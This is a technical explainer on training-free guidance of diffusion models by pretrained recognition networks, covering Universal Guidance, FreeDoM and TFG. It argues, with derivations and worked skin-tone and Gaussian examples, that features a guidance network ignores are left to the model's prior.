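# How the Blind Spots of Recognition Models Limit Training-Free Guided Diffusion

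## How a pretrained recognition model steers a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. Without guidance, it produces images from its prior, the distribution it learned from its training images. For example, a model trained on photographs of faces produces faces, but the user cannot choose whose. Training-free guidance methods, which date in their general form from 2023, let the user make such choices without retraining anything. They use an existing network, such as a face recogniser or an image classifier, as the guidance network. From its output they compute the guidance loss, a number that falls as the image gets closer to the request. At every denoising step, the method adjusts the partly denoised image in the direction that lowers this loss.

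This arrangement is cheap because many kinds of recognition network are free to download and one diffusion model can serve many kinds of request. However, the loss responds only to features that the guidance network registers. For example, a face-recognition network may give nearly the same output for a person whatever their hair looks like. The diffusion model will then fill in the hair from its prior, which may or may not be correct. Such a feature is a blind spot of the guidance network. How much harm a blind spot does depends on how the two networks interact during sampling.

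### Noising, denoising and the clean-image estimate

To train a diffusion model, engineers take a clean image x₀, pick a noise level t between 0 and T, and mix the image with random Gaussian noise ε:

x_t = √α_t · x₀ + σ_t · ε, with σ_t = √(1 − α_t)

The number α_t falls from about 1 at t = 0 to about 0 at t = T, so the image fades as the noise rises. At α_t = 0.25, the image has weight 0.5 and the noise has weight 0.87. A neural network ε_θ(x_t, t) learns to predict the noise in the mixture x_t. If the network is perfectly trained, its prediction equals −σ_t times the score, which is the gradient of log p_t(x_t) and points in the direction in which noisy images become more probable. A network trained only to predict noise therefore also learns, at every noise level, how to change a noisy image to make it more plausible.

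Solving the mixing formula for x₀, with the predicted noise in place of the true noise, gives the clean-image estimate:

x̂₀ = (x_t − σ_t · ε_θ(x_t, t)) / √α_t

By Tweedie's formula, a result from statistics, this estimate equals E[x₀ | x_t] under perfect training. This is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, each weighted by its probability. At high noise, many different faces are compatible with x_t, so their average is a blur. Near the end of sampling, only one picture remains possible, and the estimate is practically that picture. *Adaptive Auxiliary Prompt Blending for Target-Faithful Diffusion Generation* (2026), following earlier work by Um and colleagues, points out that frequent samples dominate the average, so the estimate drifts towards the majority features of the training data.

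Generation runs the process backwards. The sampler starts from pure noise x_T, computes the estimate x̂₀, and mixes it with noise at the slightly lower level t − 1. In the deterministic form of DDIM, a widely used sampler, the new noisy image is √α_{t−1} · x̂₀ + σ_{t−1} · ε_θ(x_t, t). Repeating this step about a hundred times produces a finished image.

### The distribution that guidance aims at

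Guidance needs a statement of what it is trying to sample. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, write the target as the prior reweighted by the loss. With an explicit strength λ, the formula is

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · exp(−λ · ℓ(f(x), c))

The tilted distribution includes a prior, p(x), which keeps the result looking like a real picture. The network f turns an image into an output that can be compared with a request: class probabilities, a segmentation map that labels each pixel, or an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the image. The target c is the desired output, and ℓ measures the mismatch between the two. The diffusion model receives only the gradient of this mismatch, not c itself.

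The strength λ sets how much weight a low loss gets relative to high probability under the prior. If two images are equally probable under the prior and their losses differ by 0.5, then with λ = 2 the image with the lower loss is e¹, or about 2.7, times as probable under the tilted distribution. With λ = 10 the factor is e⁵, or about 148. At λ = 0 the tilted distribution equals the prior, and at very large λ only the images with the lowest loss remain.

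A face-identity loss is the distance between a face-recognition network's embeddings of a reference photograph and of the image being generated. This distance is small for two photographs of the same person.

To draw samples from the tilted distribution, the sampler needs its score at every noise level. Bayes' rule splits that score into two parts:

∇ log p_t(x_t | c) = ∇ log p_t(x_t) + ∇ log E[exp(−λ · ℓ(f(x₀), c)) | x_t]

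The diffusion model already supplies the first part. The second part is hard to compute because it requires using the guidance network to score every clean image that x_t might still become, averaging the scores, and finding how that average changes as x_t changes. Doing this without approximation would mean generating many finished images at each of the hundred steps.

### Classifier guidance and the training-free shortcut

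In 2021, Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol trained a network to predict the second part. Their method, classifier guidance, uses a classifier that takes a noisy image and its noise level and estimates the class of the clean image. As *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes it, one corrupts labelled images to level t, trains the classifier on them, and adds its input gradient to the unconditional score. A well-trained classifier approximates the average directly, because it has learned from many noisy images which classes they usually came from. Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans later introduced classifier-free guidance, which drops the separate classifier and trains the diffusion model itself with and without the condition. Both methods require new training for each new type of request.

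Ordinary recognition networks are trained on clean images, so their gradients carry little meaning when they are applied directly to the noisy x_t. Nichol and colleagues guided a diffusion model with CLIP, OpenAI's network for matching images with text, but they first had to retrain CLIP from scratch on noisy images. Training-free guidance leaves the network unchanged and instead gives it the clean-image estimate x̂₀, which may be blurry but contains no visible noise.

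In the formula this amounts to moving the expectation inside the loss:

E[exp(−λ · ℓ(f(x₀), c)) | x_t] ≈ exp(−λ · ℓ(f(E[x₀ | x_t]), c))

The left side is the average score over all possible clean images, while the right side is the score of the average image. Taking the logarithm of the right side cancels the exponential, and the gradient is then −λ∇ℓ(f(x̂₀), c), which backpropagation can compute with one pass through the two networks.

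A one-pixel picture shows how training-free guidance differs from exact guidance. Suppose x_t is compatible with just two clean values, +1 with probability p and −1 with probability 1 − p, and the target is +1, with loss (1 − x₀)². The loss is 0 for the right value and 4 for the wrong one, so exact guidance follows the gradient of log(p + (1 − p)e^(−4λ)). Training-free guidance evaluates the loss at the average value, 2p − 1, and so follows the gradient of −4λ(1 − p)². At p = ½ and λ = 1, the slopes with respect to p are about 1.9 for exact guidance and 4 for training-free guidance. At λ = 10 they are 2 and 40. The exact slope levels off because raising λ adds almost nothing once e^(−4λ) is negligible, while the training-free slope keeps growing in proportion to λ. At p = ½, the training-free method also evaluates its loss at 0, a value that neither clean picture has, which corresponds to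 the blurred face in a real sampler.

The two sides are equal when only one clean image is possible given x_t, so the approximation improves as the noise falls. It is poor early in sampling, and Shen and colleagues cite a proof that the training-free term does not in general approximate the exact one. They propose treating the method as optimisation instead, where each step lowers the guidance loss a little and the diffusion model keeps the result near its prior. Under smoothness assumptions on both networks, they prove that the loss must fall once the noise is low enough. When they guided an ImageNet diffusion model with a standard classifier, the measured loss oscillated at first and then dropped quickly. The loss also dropped in a run that failed to produce the requested bird. This is a symptom of adversarial gradients, which lower the loss through changes that people do not perceive as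 the requested feature.

### One step of Universal Guidance

Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which Hyungjin Chung and colleagues published in 2022 for repairing degraded images, was the first method to follow a gradient through the clean-image estimate, at least among the direct predecessors. In early 2023, *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, by Bansal, Chu and colleagues, and FreeDoM extended the technique to almost any recognition network. Later work, such as *Adversarial Learning of Classifier-Free Guidance Schedules* (2026), credits *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models* with pioneering the area.

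A Universal Guidance step begins at a noisy image x_t. The sampler computes the predicted noise and from it x̂₀, exactly as it would without guidance. The guidance network processes x̂₀, the loss compares the output with the target, and backpropagation carries the gradient back through the guidance network, through the formula for x̂₀ and through the diffusion model to x_t. Forward guidance then corrects the predicted noise:

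ε̂ = ε_θ(x_t, t) + s(t) · ∇ℓ(f(x̂₀), c)

The sampler subtracts the predicted noise, so adding the gradient to that noise moves the picture in the direction that lowers the loss. The factor s(t) serves as λ and has no natural scale, because losses from different networks come in different units. In the fuller version that Bansal and colleagues published in 2024, s(t) is σ_t times a constant that ranges from 6 for style transfer to 20,000 for faces.

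Sending the gradient through the diffusion model changes how it is distributed across the image. Under perfect training, the gradient at x_t equals the gradient at x̂₀ multiplied by the covariance of the clean images compatible with x_t, times the constant √α_t/σ_t². *TFG* (Ye, Lin et al., 2024), which merges the main training-free methods into one algorithm, explains that parts of the picture that vary together therefore reinforce one another's guidance, while parts that vary in opposite directions can cancel each other's. Guidance on one region of a face thus spreads to whatever the prior associates with it, including regions that had no gradient of their own.

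Forward guidance sometimes yields a realistic image that does not match the request. Raising s(t) is a poor remedy because the image can then leave the range of plausible images faster than the denoiser can bring it back. Backward guidance supplements forward guidance by searching for a change Δ to the clean-image estimate x̂₀ that minimizes ℓ(f(x̂₀ + Δ), c). It starts from Δ = 0 and takes m steps of gradient descent. These steps run only through the guidance network, so they take less compute than forward guidance. The method then subtracts (√α_t/σ_t) · Δ from ε̂, which gives the noise prediction that would have produced x̂₀ + Δ.

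With an unconditional ImageNet model and an object detector as guidance network, the addition raised the score for placing the right objects in the requested boxes (mean average precision, at most 1) from 0.39 to 0.90 for one layout and from 0.18 to 0.36 for another. With Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, the team found forward guidance sufficient and set m to zero in all cases, including faces. Stable Diffusion denoises a compressed code rather than pixels, so the method runs the estimate through the model's image decoder before passing it to the guidance network.

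The last part of the step is repeated re-noising. Having moved from x_t to x_{t−1} with the corrected noise, the sampler adds just enough fresh noise to return to level t:

x_t ← √(α_t/α_{t−1}) · x_{t−1} + √(1 − α_t/α_{t−1}) · ε′

and does the whole step again, k times in all, before it finally moves on. Bansal and colleagues introduced this because guided images often contained artefacts and no setting of s(t) removed them while keeping the match. Their interpretation is that the repetitions let the sampler explore different plausible images at one noise level until it finds one that also satisfies the loss. For segmentation on Stable Diffusion they used k = 10, with a corresponding increase in running time.

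### FreeDoM: an energy function and time travel

*FreeDoM* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reaches nearly the same update from a different starting point, an energy E(c, x_t) that is non-negative and equals zero when the noisy image fits the condition perfectly. It sets p(c | x_t) proportional to exp(−λE(c, x_t)). No ready-made network computes such an energy for noisy images, so *FreeDoM* replaces it with a distance computed on the clean-image estimate x̂₀. One network maps the condition into a feature space, another maps x̂₀ into the same space, and the energy is the distance between the two points. For face identity, *FreeDoM* embeds both the reference photograph and the estimate with ArcFace, a widely used recognition network, where Universal Guidance had used the older FaceNet.

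FreeDoM takes an ordinary unguided step from x_t to x_{t−1}, computes the gradient of the distance with respect to x_t, and subtracts ρ_t times that gradient from x_{t−1}. Universal Guidance instead corrects the noise prediction before the sampler takes its step. Apart from scaling, which ρ_t can absorb, this makes little difference.

On human faces this worked within 100 sampling steps. On ImageNet, which has a thousand kinds of object, the results often had little to do with the request. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the unconditional model, which in a broad domain can go in many directions besides the one that guidance suggests. Their remedy, which they call time travel, is the same re-noising as in Universal Guidance, with the same formula for taking x_{t−1} back to x_t. They divide sampling into three stages: a chaotic stage, when x̂₀ is too blurred for the guidance to do anything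 sensible, a semantic stage, when most of the content takes shape, and a refinement stage, when little changes. They found that repeating steps helps only in the semantic stage, so FreeDoM repeats them only there. On the same graphics card, the team measured about 84 seconds for one style-guided image of 512 × 512 pixels with FreeDoM, against about 40 minutes with the public Universal Guidance code.

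The stages of sampling affect any feature the loss doesn't specify. If most content settles during a limited middle stage, a feature that gets no useful gradient then is largely fixed by the time x̂₀ is sharp enough to judge.

### Training-free methods in 2025 and 2026

By 2024 there were so many variants that it was hard to choose among them. Ye and colleagues showed that five of them are special cases of a single algorithm, training-free guidance (TFG), with some of its controls set to zero. Three are the methods described above. The other two are loss-guided diffusion (LGD), which evaluates the loss on noisy copies of x̂₀, and manifold preserving guided diffusion (MPGD), which saves computation by not backpropagating through the diffusion model.

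| Method | Gradient through the diffusion model | Gradient on the clean-image estimate only | Loss smoothed with noise | Re-noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | yes | no | no | no |
| LGD | yes | no | yes | no |
| MPGD | no | yes | no | no |
| FreeDoM | yes | no | no | yes |
| Universal Guidance | yes | yes | no | yes |
| TFG | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The smoothing column refers to LGD's noisy copies of x̂₀, which were meant to correct the approximation by representing the many clean images that x_t might become. Shen and colleagues argue that this cannot work for images because, in so many dimensions, random copies all land on a thin shell around x̂₀, and the real candidates are probably elsewhere. Ye and colleagues found that accuracy stayed at about 65 per cent whether they averaged over one, two or four copies. If the copies estimated an expectation, more of them should have helped.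 Ye and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from the randomness itself.

The TFG paper compared all six methods on 16 tasks, from deblurring to molecule design, after an automatic search for good settings. TFG beat the best older method by an average of 7.4 per cent according to the results section, or 8.5 per cent according to the abstract. The second-best method varied by task. TFG did worse than trained guidance on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. Guidance with a classifier trained on noisy images produced the requested class 85 per cent of the time, while TFG managed 52 per cent with one pass per step and 77 per cent with four, which took about four times as much computation.

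Many recent image models are flow models, which learn a velocity from noise to image, and *TFG-Flow* (2025) extended training-free guidance to flow models that handle both discrete and continuous data. Newer models also differ in what the network outputs, which affects x̂₀. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (Lee and Lee, 2026) defines the noisy image as t · x + (1 − t) · ε, where t = 0 is pure noise and t = 1 is the image. If the network predicts the noise, recovering the clean image multiplies the network's error by (1 − t)/t, which is 19 at t = 0.05 and grows without limit as t approaches 0. If it predicts the velocity, the factor is 1 − t, which never exceeds 1. If it predicts the clean image directly, no recovery is needed.

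Lee and Lee tested the effect on an artificial problem in which realistic samples lie on two crossed lines inside a 512-dimensional space. Under strong guidance, 93 per cent of samples stayed near the lines with clean-image prediction, 21.5 per cent with velocity prediction and 0.5 per cent with noise prediction. The models had the same architecture and training, so the type of prediction caused the difference. The order was the same on photographs of 143 bird species, but the gaps were narrower, and the models compared there also differ in design. The ranking held for the guidance methods DPS, LGD and FreeDoM. All three still run on current transformer-based generators, but the quality of x̂₀ matters at least as much as which method is used.

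The basic update is also used outside image generation. *Sample-Efficient Diffusion-based Reinforcement Learning with Critic Guidance* (2026) presents it as a generic rule that shifts each denoising step against the gradient of a loss on the clean estimate, and *Refining Compositional Diffusion for Reliable Long-Horizon Planning* (2026) applies the same approximation to sequences of actions. In materials science, *Finetuning-Free Diffusion Model with Adaptive Constraint Guidance for Inorganic Crystal Structure Generation* (2026) follows Universal Guidance but omits TFG's smoothing, on the grounds that re-noising already averages over random variations.

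Newer methods for images mostly try to estimate or replace the awkward second term. *Inference-Time Alignment for Diffusion Models via Variationally Stable Doob's Matching* (2026) sorts them into those that approximate the guidance and those that learn it, which gives up some of the appeal of a training-free approach. *Steepest Guidance* (2026), a training-free method tested on text-to-image generation, optimises the reward locally at each step, so it doesn't need to estimate the exact term. Other methods don't use gradients. *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (2025) distinguishes gradient guidance from sampling-based guidance, which draws several candidates and keeps the ones that score well. *Alignment of Diffusion Model and Flow Matching for Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) includes a gradient-free design that approximates the expectation with a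 weighted set of finished samples. This removes the error of scoring a blurred average, but the weights still come from a reward function, so they don't reflect any feature the reward leaves out.

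## Why a loss cannot steer what its network ignores

The request influences guidance only through the guidance loss, which depends on the image only through the guidance network's output. Two images with the same output therefore have the same loss, even if they differ in other ways, so exact guidance cannot change how likely one is relative to the other. This holds for any guidance network, any loss computed from its output and any guidance strength.

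### Images with the same output keep their relative probabilities

Take two images x₁ and x₂ that the guidance network maps to the same output, so that f(x₁) = f(x₂). Write p_λ for the tilted distribution at strength λ. The ratio of the two images' probabilities is

p_λ(x₁) / p_λ(x₂) = [p(x₁) · exp(−λ · ℓ(f(x₁), c))] / [p(x₂) · exp(−λ · ℓ(f(x₂), c))] = p(x₁) / p(x₂)

The two exponentials are equal and cancel. If the first image is three times as probable as the second under the prior, it is still three times as probable under exact guidance.

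The same cancellation works for whole groups of images. Let z stand for an output and a for some attribute, such as dark hair. All images with output z carry the same weight w(z) = exp(−λ · ℓ(z, c)), so the share of them that have the attribute is

p_λ(a | z) = [w(z) · p(a, z)] / [w(z) · p(z)] = p(a | z)

Guidance does change how often each output occurs. The overall frequency of the attribute is an average over outputs:

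p_λ(a) = Σ_z p_λ(z) · p(a | z), where p_λ(z) ∝ p(z) · w(z)

Most real attributes fall between two extremes. If the network detects dark hair perfectly, p(a | z) is 0 or 1 for every output z, so guiding an image toward a given output also determines whether the hair is dark. If the output carries no information about hair, p(a | z) equals p(a) for every z, and guided images have dark hair as often as unguided ones.

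Embeddings are continuous, so any one exact embedding has probability zero and the fraction above would divide by zero. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), a paper on tilting a generator with several surrogate rewards, proves the general version without that division and calls it level-set invariance. A level set is the set of all inputs for which a function has the same value. The proof uses a standard identity, which *Discrete Tilt Matching* (2026) states as a lemma. A conditional average under a reweighted distribution equals the conditional average of the weighted quantity divided by the conditional average of the weight. When the condition fixes the weight, the weight comes out of both averages and cancels.

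The same result holds for any positive weight that depends only on the network's output, not just the exponential. Replacing one distance between embeddings with another therefore cannot restore a feature that the embedding lacks, but it can lose more. *ExpertGen* (Shi and Fu, 2025) guides faces with one minus the cosine of the angle between two ArcFace embeddings. This loss ignores an embedding's length and is equal for all embeddings at the same angle from the target. Guidance then keeps the prior's proportions among all images with equal loss, which is a larger set than the images that share an embedding.

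Another explanation comes from how little exponential tilting changes a distribution. *The Reweighting Principle in Statistical Mechanics* (2026) derives tilting as the smallest departure from a reference distribution, measured by relative entropy, that achieves a required average. Relative entropy is the sum of one part for changes in how often each output occurs and another for changes in the relative probabilities of images that share an output. Changes of the second kind increase the relative entropy without affecting the loss, so the smallest departure leaves those relative probabilities as they were.

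Real samplers only approximate the tilted distribution, and their errors can push an ignored feature away from p(a | z). However, these errors are the same for every reference photograph with the same embedding, because the sampler receives only the embedding, not the photograph. If someone recolours the hair in the reference and the embedding does not change, the sampler will produce exactly the same picture from the same random noise.

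### What more strength can and cannot do

Raising the steering strength λ lowers the average loss or leaves it unchanged. *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) shows that the average reward grows with λ at a rate equal to the variance of the reward, which is never negative. The same result applies to a loss, with the sign reversed.

The conditional frequencies p(a | z) do not depend on the guidance strength λ. The attribute's overall frequency can still shift, because raising λ puts more weight on the best-matching outputs in the average. But it always stays between the lowest and highest values of p(a | z), and at very high λ it settles at the value for the best-matching outputs.

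An example with skin tone shows how large this shift can be. Suppose that, without guidance, the prior generates 200 dark-skinned faces and 800 light-skinned ones out of every 1,000, and that the reference photograph shows a dark-skinned person. A generated face counts as a match if its embedding falls in a small region around the reference's.

If the region holds 10 per cent of each group, it contains 20 dark-skinned and 80 light-skinned faces, so strong guidance produces dark-skinned faces 20 per cent of the time, as often as no guidance. If it holds 10 per cent of the dark-skinned faces and 5 per cent of the light-skinned ones, it contains 20 dark-skinned and 40 light-skinned faces, and the dark-skinned share is one third. If it holds only 0.5 per cent of the light-skinned faces, it contains 4 of them, and the dark-skinned share is 83 per cent.

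Guidance of finite strength gives intermediate figures. The table assumes a loss of 0 inside the region and 1 outside.

| Share of dark-skinned / light-skinned faces inside the region | No guidance | λ = 2 | λ = 5 | λ = 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 10% / 5% | 20% | 24% | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| 10% / 0.5% | 20% | 28% | 69% | 83% | 83% |

In the limit of strong guidance, only the ratio of the two shares matters, so the figures would be the same if the region held one face in a million instead of one in ten. The odds of a dark-skinned face start at 1 to 4, and guidance multiplies them by the ratio. A ratio of 2 gives odds of 1 to 2, and a ratio of 20 gives 5 to 1. A 95 per cent chance of a dark-skinned face would require a ratio of 76. The next section examines the evidence on how far real face-recognition networks separate skin tones.

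The prior matters as much as the network. If the generator made dark-skinned and light-skinned faces equally often, the same ratio of 2 would make the share two thirds instead of one third. Two users with the same reference photograph and guidance network can therefore get different skin tones if they use different diffusion models.

For some purposes, proportions like these are what a fair system should produce. *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes* (Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues, 2021) studies the reconstruction of images from incomplete measurements, such as a small, blurred photograph. It defines Conditional Proportional Representation, under which each group should appear among the reconstructions as often as it does among the true images that fit the measurement. Sampling from the exact conditional distribution achieves this without anyone having to specify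 the groups. Exact guidance does something similar, with the embedding as the measurement. But proportional representation is a property of many pictures, so it doesn't help a user who wants a picture of one dark-skinned person and gets a light-skinned face two times out of three.

### How the gradient reaches an ignored feature

Under perfect training, as before, the training-free gradient at x_t is the gradient at the clean-image estimate times a covariance and a constant. Writing out the guidance network's part gives

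∇_{x_t} ℓ = (√α_t / σ_t²) · Cov[x₀ | x_t] · J_fᵀ · ∇_z ℓ

The last factor, ∇_z ℓ, is the direction in which the loss rises fastest as the output changes. J_f is the network's Jacobian at the clean-image estimate, a table of how much each output number changes when each pixel changes. Its transpose turns the output direction into a pattern of pixel changes, and the covariance then spreads that pattern to other pixels. Shen and colleagues derive the same decomposition, but their printed constant, 1/(σ_t²√α_t), is missing a factor of α_t under their own noising formula.

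Consider a small change d to the image, for example a slight darkening of the skin. The network is insensitive to it if J_f · d = 0. In that case the pixel pattern J_fᵀ∇_z ℓ has no component along d, since

dᵀ · J_fᵀ · ∇_z ℓ = (J_f · d)ᵀ · ∇_z ℓ = 0

An embedding network ignores many small changes to an image because its output has far fewer dimensions than its input. ArcFace usually takes a colour image of 112 × 112 pixels, or 37,632 numbers, and returns an embedding of 512 numbers. At any given image, at least 37,120 independent directions of change therefore have no effect on the embedding to first order. Most of these directions are probably meaningless pixel patterns, so the count alone does not show that the network ignores anything important.

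The covariance can still give the gradient a component along d. That component is proportional to the covariance between the amount of d and the amount of the registered pattern J_fᵀ∇_z ℓ in a clean image. If darker skin is correlated with the registered pattern among the images compatible with x_t, guidance will darken or lighten the skin as a side effect. The size and direction of this effect depend on the diffusion model's training images, not on the reference's skin tone.

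### A Gaussian example

Suppose an image has only two features, identity u and skin tone v. Under the prior, both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.3. The network outputs only u. The target is u = 2, and guidance multiplies the prior by exp(−9(u − 2)²/2).

Multiplying a Gaussian prior by a Gaussian weight gives another Gaussian, and their precisions (one over the variance) add. The prior on u has precision 1 and the weight has precision 9, so the total is 10. The new mean of u is (1 × 0 + 9 × 2)/10 = 1.80, and its variance is 0.1. For a given u, the tone has mean 0.3u and variance 0.91 under the prior, and by the invariance result, guidance changes neither. The mean tone is therefore 0.3 × 1.80 = 0.54, with a standard deviation of 0.96, only slightly less than the original 1.

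This calculation does not use the reference's tone. If the reference has v = −1, the mean tone of guided images is 1.54 too high, and only about one in twenty images has a tone of −1 or lower. If the reference has v = 0.54, the mean tone is correct, and a user might wrongly conclude that guidance copied it. Raising the strength from 9 to 99 moves the mean identity to 1.98 and the mean tone to 0.59, close to their limits of 2 and 0.6 as strength increases.

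The coupling also weakens as sampling proceeds. When the training-free gradient moves u by one unit, it moves v by 0.27 units at α_t = 0.1, by 0.16 at α_t = 0.5 and by 0.003 at α_t = 0.99. At low noise, the tone is already clear in the noisy image, so a change in identity adds little information about it. An ignored feature therefore changes with the registered ones mainly early in sampling, when the clean-image estimate is blurriest and the network's output for it is least reliable.

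### Gradients taken directly on the clean image

Backward guidance and MPGD do not backpropagate through the diffusion model, so they change the clean-image estimate along J_fᵀ∇_z ℓ, without the covariance factor. In the Gaussian example, such a step changes the estimate of u but not the estimate of v.

The coupling returns at the next denoising step, when the diffusion model receives a noisy image with a higher u and predicts a higher v because it has learned the correlation. Suppose MPGD raises the estimate of u by 0.5 at α_t = 0.5, and the noise level barely changes before the next step. The next estimate of u is then about 0.24 higher than it would have been without the change, and the estimate of v is about 0.04 higher. The ratio is the same 0.16 as before, but one step late. If MPGD makes a change at the last step, no later step can adjust the rest of the picture.

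Shen and colleagues ran into this problem when they guided a model of human motion. Their targeting loss measured only where the person ended up, so MPGD's gradient pushed the last frame strongly and was zero for every other frame. The motion often failed to reach the target. In the other methods, the covariance spread the gradient across the whole sequence. The test ran MPGD without the autoencoder it normally uses to keep results realistic, because none existed for motion data. An autoencoder, or the image decoder of a model such as Stable Diffusion, can also provide some coupling, because one change to the compressed code alters many pixels at once.

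Coupled gradients help keep a picture coherent, but they do not make an ignored feature faithful, because the coupling only moves that feature toward what is likely under the prior.

### Total and partial insensitivity

The results so far are strictest when a network ignores a feature completely. If the network is only partly insensitive to the feature, stronger guidance can help. Suppose that making a face dark-skinned, with everything else fixed, lowers the loss by δ, and that skin tone is independent of everything else under the prior. Tilting with strength λ then multiplies the odds of a dark-skinned face by e^{λδ}. If δ = 0, this factor is 1 at any strength.

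If δ = 0.01, the factor is 1.1 at λ = 10, 2.7 at λ = 100 and about 100 at λ = 460. Starting from a prior with 20 per cent dark-skinned faces, the shares are 22, 40 and 96 per cent. So in principle, a large enough λ can use even this small difference in the loss. But λ also multiplies every other difference. At λ = 460, a face whose loss is lower by 0.1 for some other reason gains a factor of about 10²⁰, enough to outweigh almost any lack of realism. In practice, the sampler produces implausible images long before it recovers a feature that affects the loss so little.

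A zero in the Jacobian also describes the network's response only near one input. A network that does not respond to a slight darkening of one face may still respond to a large one, or to the same darkening on a different face. Total insensitivity in the sense of the invariance result requires the output to stay the same over the whole range of the feature.

Trained networks often keep more information than their task needs. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) notes that Dosovitskiy and Brox had recovered colours, textures and the rough arrangement of a picture from a classifier's logits, the raw class scores it computes before turning them into probabilities. The paper obtained much better reconstructions from robust classifiers, which are trained to withstand deliberately misleading changes to the image, and concludes that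 their logits carry more detail about objects and shapes. A guidance loss may give this extra information very little weight, even though it is not strictly a blind spot because it is still present in the output.

### Different images that networks treat as the same

Several research groups have built pairs of images that look entirely different to people but that a network treats as identical. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) used an invertible classifier, meaning that the input image can be recovered exactly from the classifier's full output. The first 1,000 numbers of that output are the scores for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the classifier does not use the rest. The team combined the class scores of one photograph with the unused numbers of another, then ran the network backwards to produce an image.

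The resulting pictures looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first, and this worked for almost any pair. The invertible classifier had an error rate of 29.5 per cent, close to the 28.7 per cent of VGG19, a standard network. A gradient search also found images with nearly matching scores for ResNet-152, another standard network, so invertibility was not the cause.

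Jacobsen and colleagues put much of the blame on cross-entropy, the usual training loss for classifiers. Once a few features suffice to predict the label, cross-entropy does not push the network to use the others. To test this, they gave each of the ten handwritten digits in the training images its own kind of background texture. A standard network made no errors on these images, but when textures and digits were paired at random, its error rate was 88 per cent, close to the 90 per cent expected from guessing. The network had learned the texture and largely ignored the digit. If used for guidance, it would steer the image towards the right texture and leave the shape of the digit mostly to the prior. A modified training loss, which penalises class information in the unused part of the output, reduced the invertible classifier's error, but only from 74 to 60 per cent.

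*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of networks. The term "metamer" comes from colour vision, where lights with different wavelengths can look the same because they excite each of the eye's three types of colour sensor equally. A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same activations in a network as a natural image does. The researchers started from white noise, used gradient descent to match the natural image's activations at a chosen stage of the network, and then asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories.

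People recognised metamers from early stages, but performed near chance on those from the late stages of all ten standard vision networks, even though the networks themselves still classified them correctly. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. Networks trained without labels gave similar results, so labels and cross-entropy cannot be the whole explanation. Adversarial training, which makes a network robust by training it on misleading images, made the metamers easier to recognise, though still harder than natural images. How well other networks recognised a network's metamers was a good predictor of how well people did, which suggests that each network has blind spots of its own. Guidance with several networks at once may therefore help, provided that their blind spots differ in the feature that matters.

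A robust network can have large blind spots too. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (Balasubramanian, Sriramanan et al., 2023) uses the fact that the gradient of a smooth function is perpendicular to its level sets. Its algorithm moves from one photograph towards another and, at each step, removes the part of the movement that lies along the gradient of the network's confidence. A small correction then restores any confidence lost because the level set curves. The algorithm turned a goose into what people see as a Scottish terrier, while a ResNet-50 remained highly confident that it was a goose. The confidence also stayed high along the straight line between the original picture and the altered one. The same was true of a ResNet-50 with adversarial training, and of almost any pair of pictures tested.

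This finding is weaker than showing that two images have the same embedding, because the algorithm preserves only the confidence in one class. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports a stronger result, that very different images can have almost identical embeddings in vision transformers, the architecture of many current recognition networks.

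Networks can also register differences that people miss. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) changed photographs along directions that a robust ResNet-50 registers, and adjusted the size of each change until people could just see it. People were less sensitive to changes in the network's early, low-level features than to changes in its late ones. A guidance loss on early features may therefore penalize some differences that nobody notices.

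### What equivalent images look like under a realistic prior

For guidance, the size of a level set matters less than which of its images the diffusion model is likely to produce. By the invariance result, exact guidance weights each image in the set by its probability under the prior. A metamer that looks like noise has almost no prior probability, so exact guidance would almost never generate it, although approximate guidance may drift towards such images through adversarial gradients. The experiments above therefore show that networks discard a great deal of information, but they do not identify which features of a realistic face will vary.

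Finding out what a network ignores requires sampling realistic images that share an output, that is, sampling from p(x | z), the distribution that guidance does not change. *High Fidelity Visualization of What Your Self-Supervised Representation Knows About* (Bordes, Balestriero and Vincent, 2021) does this by training a diffusion model to take an embedding as input, then comparing several images generated from one embedding. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) uses the same method and interprets the results by the rule that the embedding contains the qualities the samples share and lacks those that vary. The second half of this rule is safer than the first, because a quality can also stay constant when nearly all images in the prior have it, or when it correlates strongly with something the embedding does contain.

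Bordes and colleagues compared two layers of networks trained without labels. The 2,048 numbers produced by the backbone, the main part of the network, preserved the object's size, the background colours and whether the picture was in colour or greyscale. During training, a small additional network called the projector processes these numbers further. Its output still seemed to encode the object's size, but it had lost the background colour and the distinction between colour and greyscale. A guidance loss on the projector's output would leave these two properties to the prior, while a loss on the backbone's output could steer them. The blind spots of a guidance loss therefore depend on which layer supplies its embedding, as well as on the network.

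Rombach, Esser and Ommer (2020), in *Making Sense of CNNs*, applied a related method to FaceNet, the face-recognition network later used in Universal Guidance. They trained an invertible network to combine a FaceNet representation with random numbers and produce realistic faces that share the representation. For each of several layers, they generated 250 such faces from each of 100 photographs. The variety among the faces grew roughly exponentially with layer depth, so most of the information loss happens late in the network, close to the embedding that guidance uses. Pose varied more in the deeper layers, as one would expect of a network that should recognise people from any angle, but glasses remained visible at every layer. They also edited single attributes, measured how far the embedding moved, and found it particularly sensitive to gender and glasses. A guidance loss built on FaceNet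 can therefore steer the generated image towards the glasses in the reference photograph as if they were part of the face.

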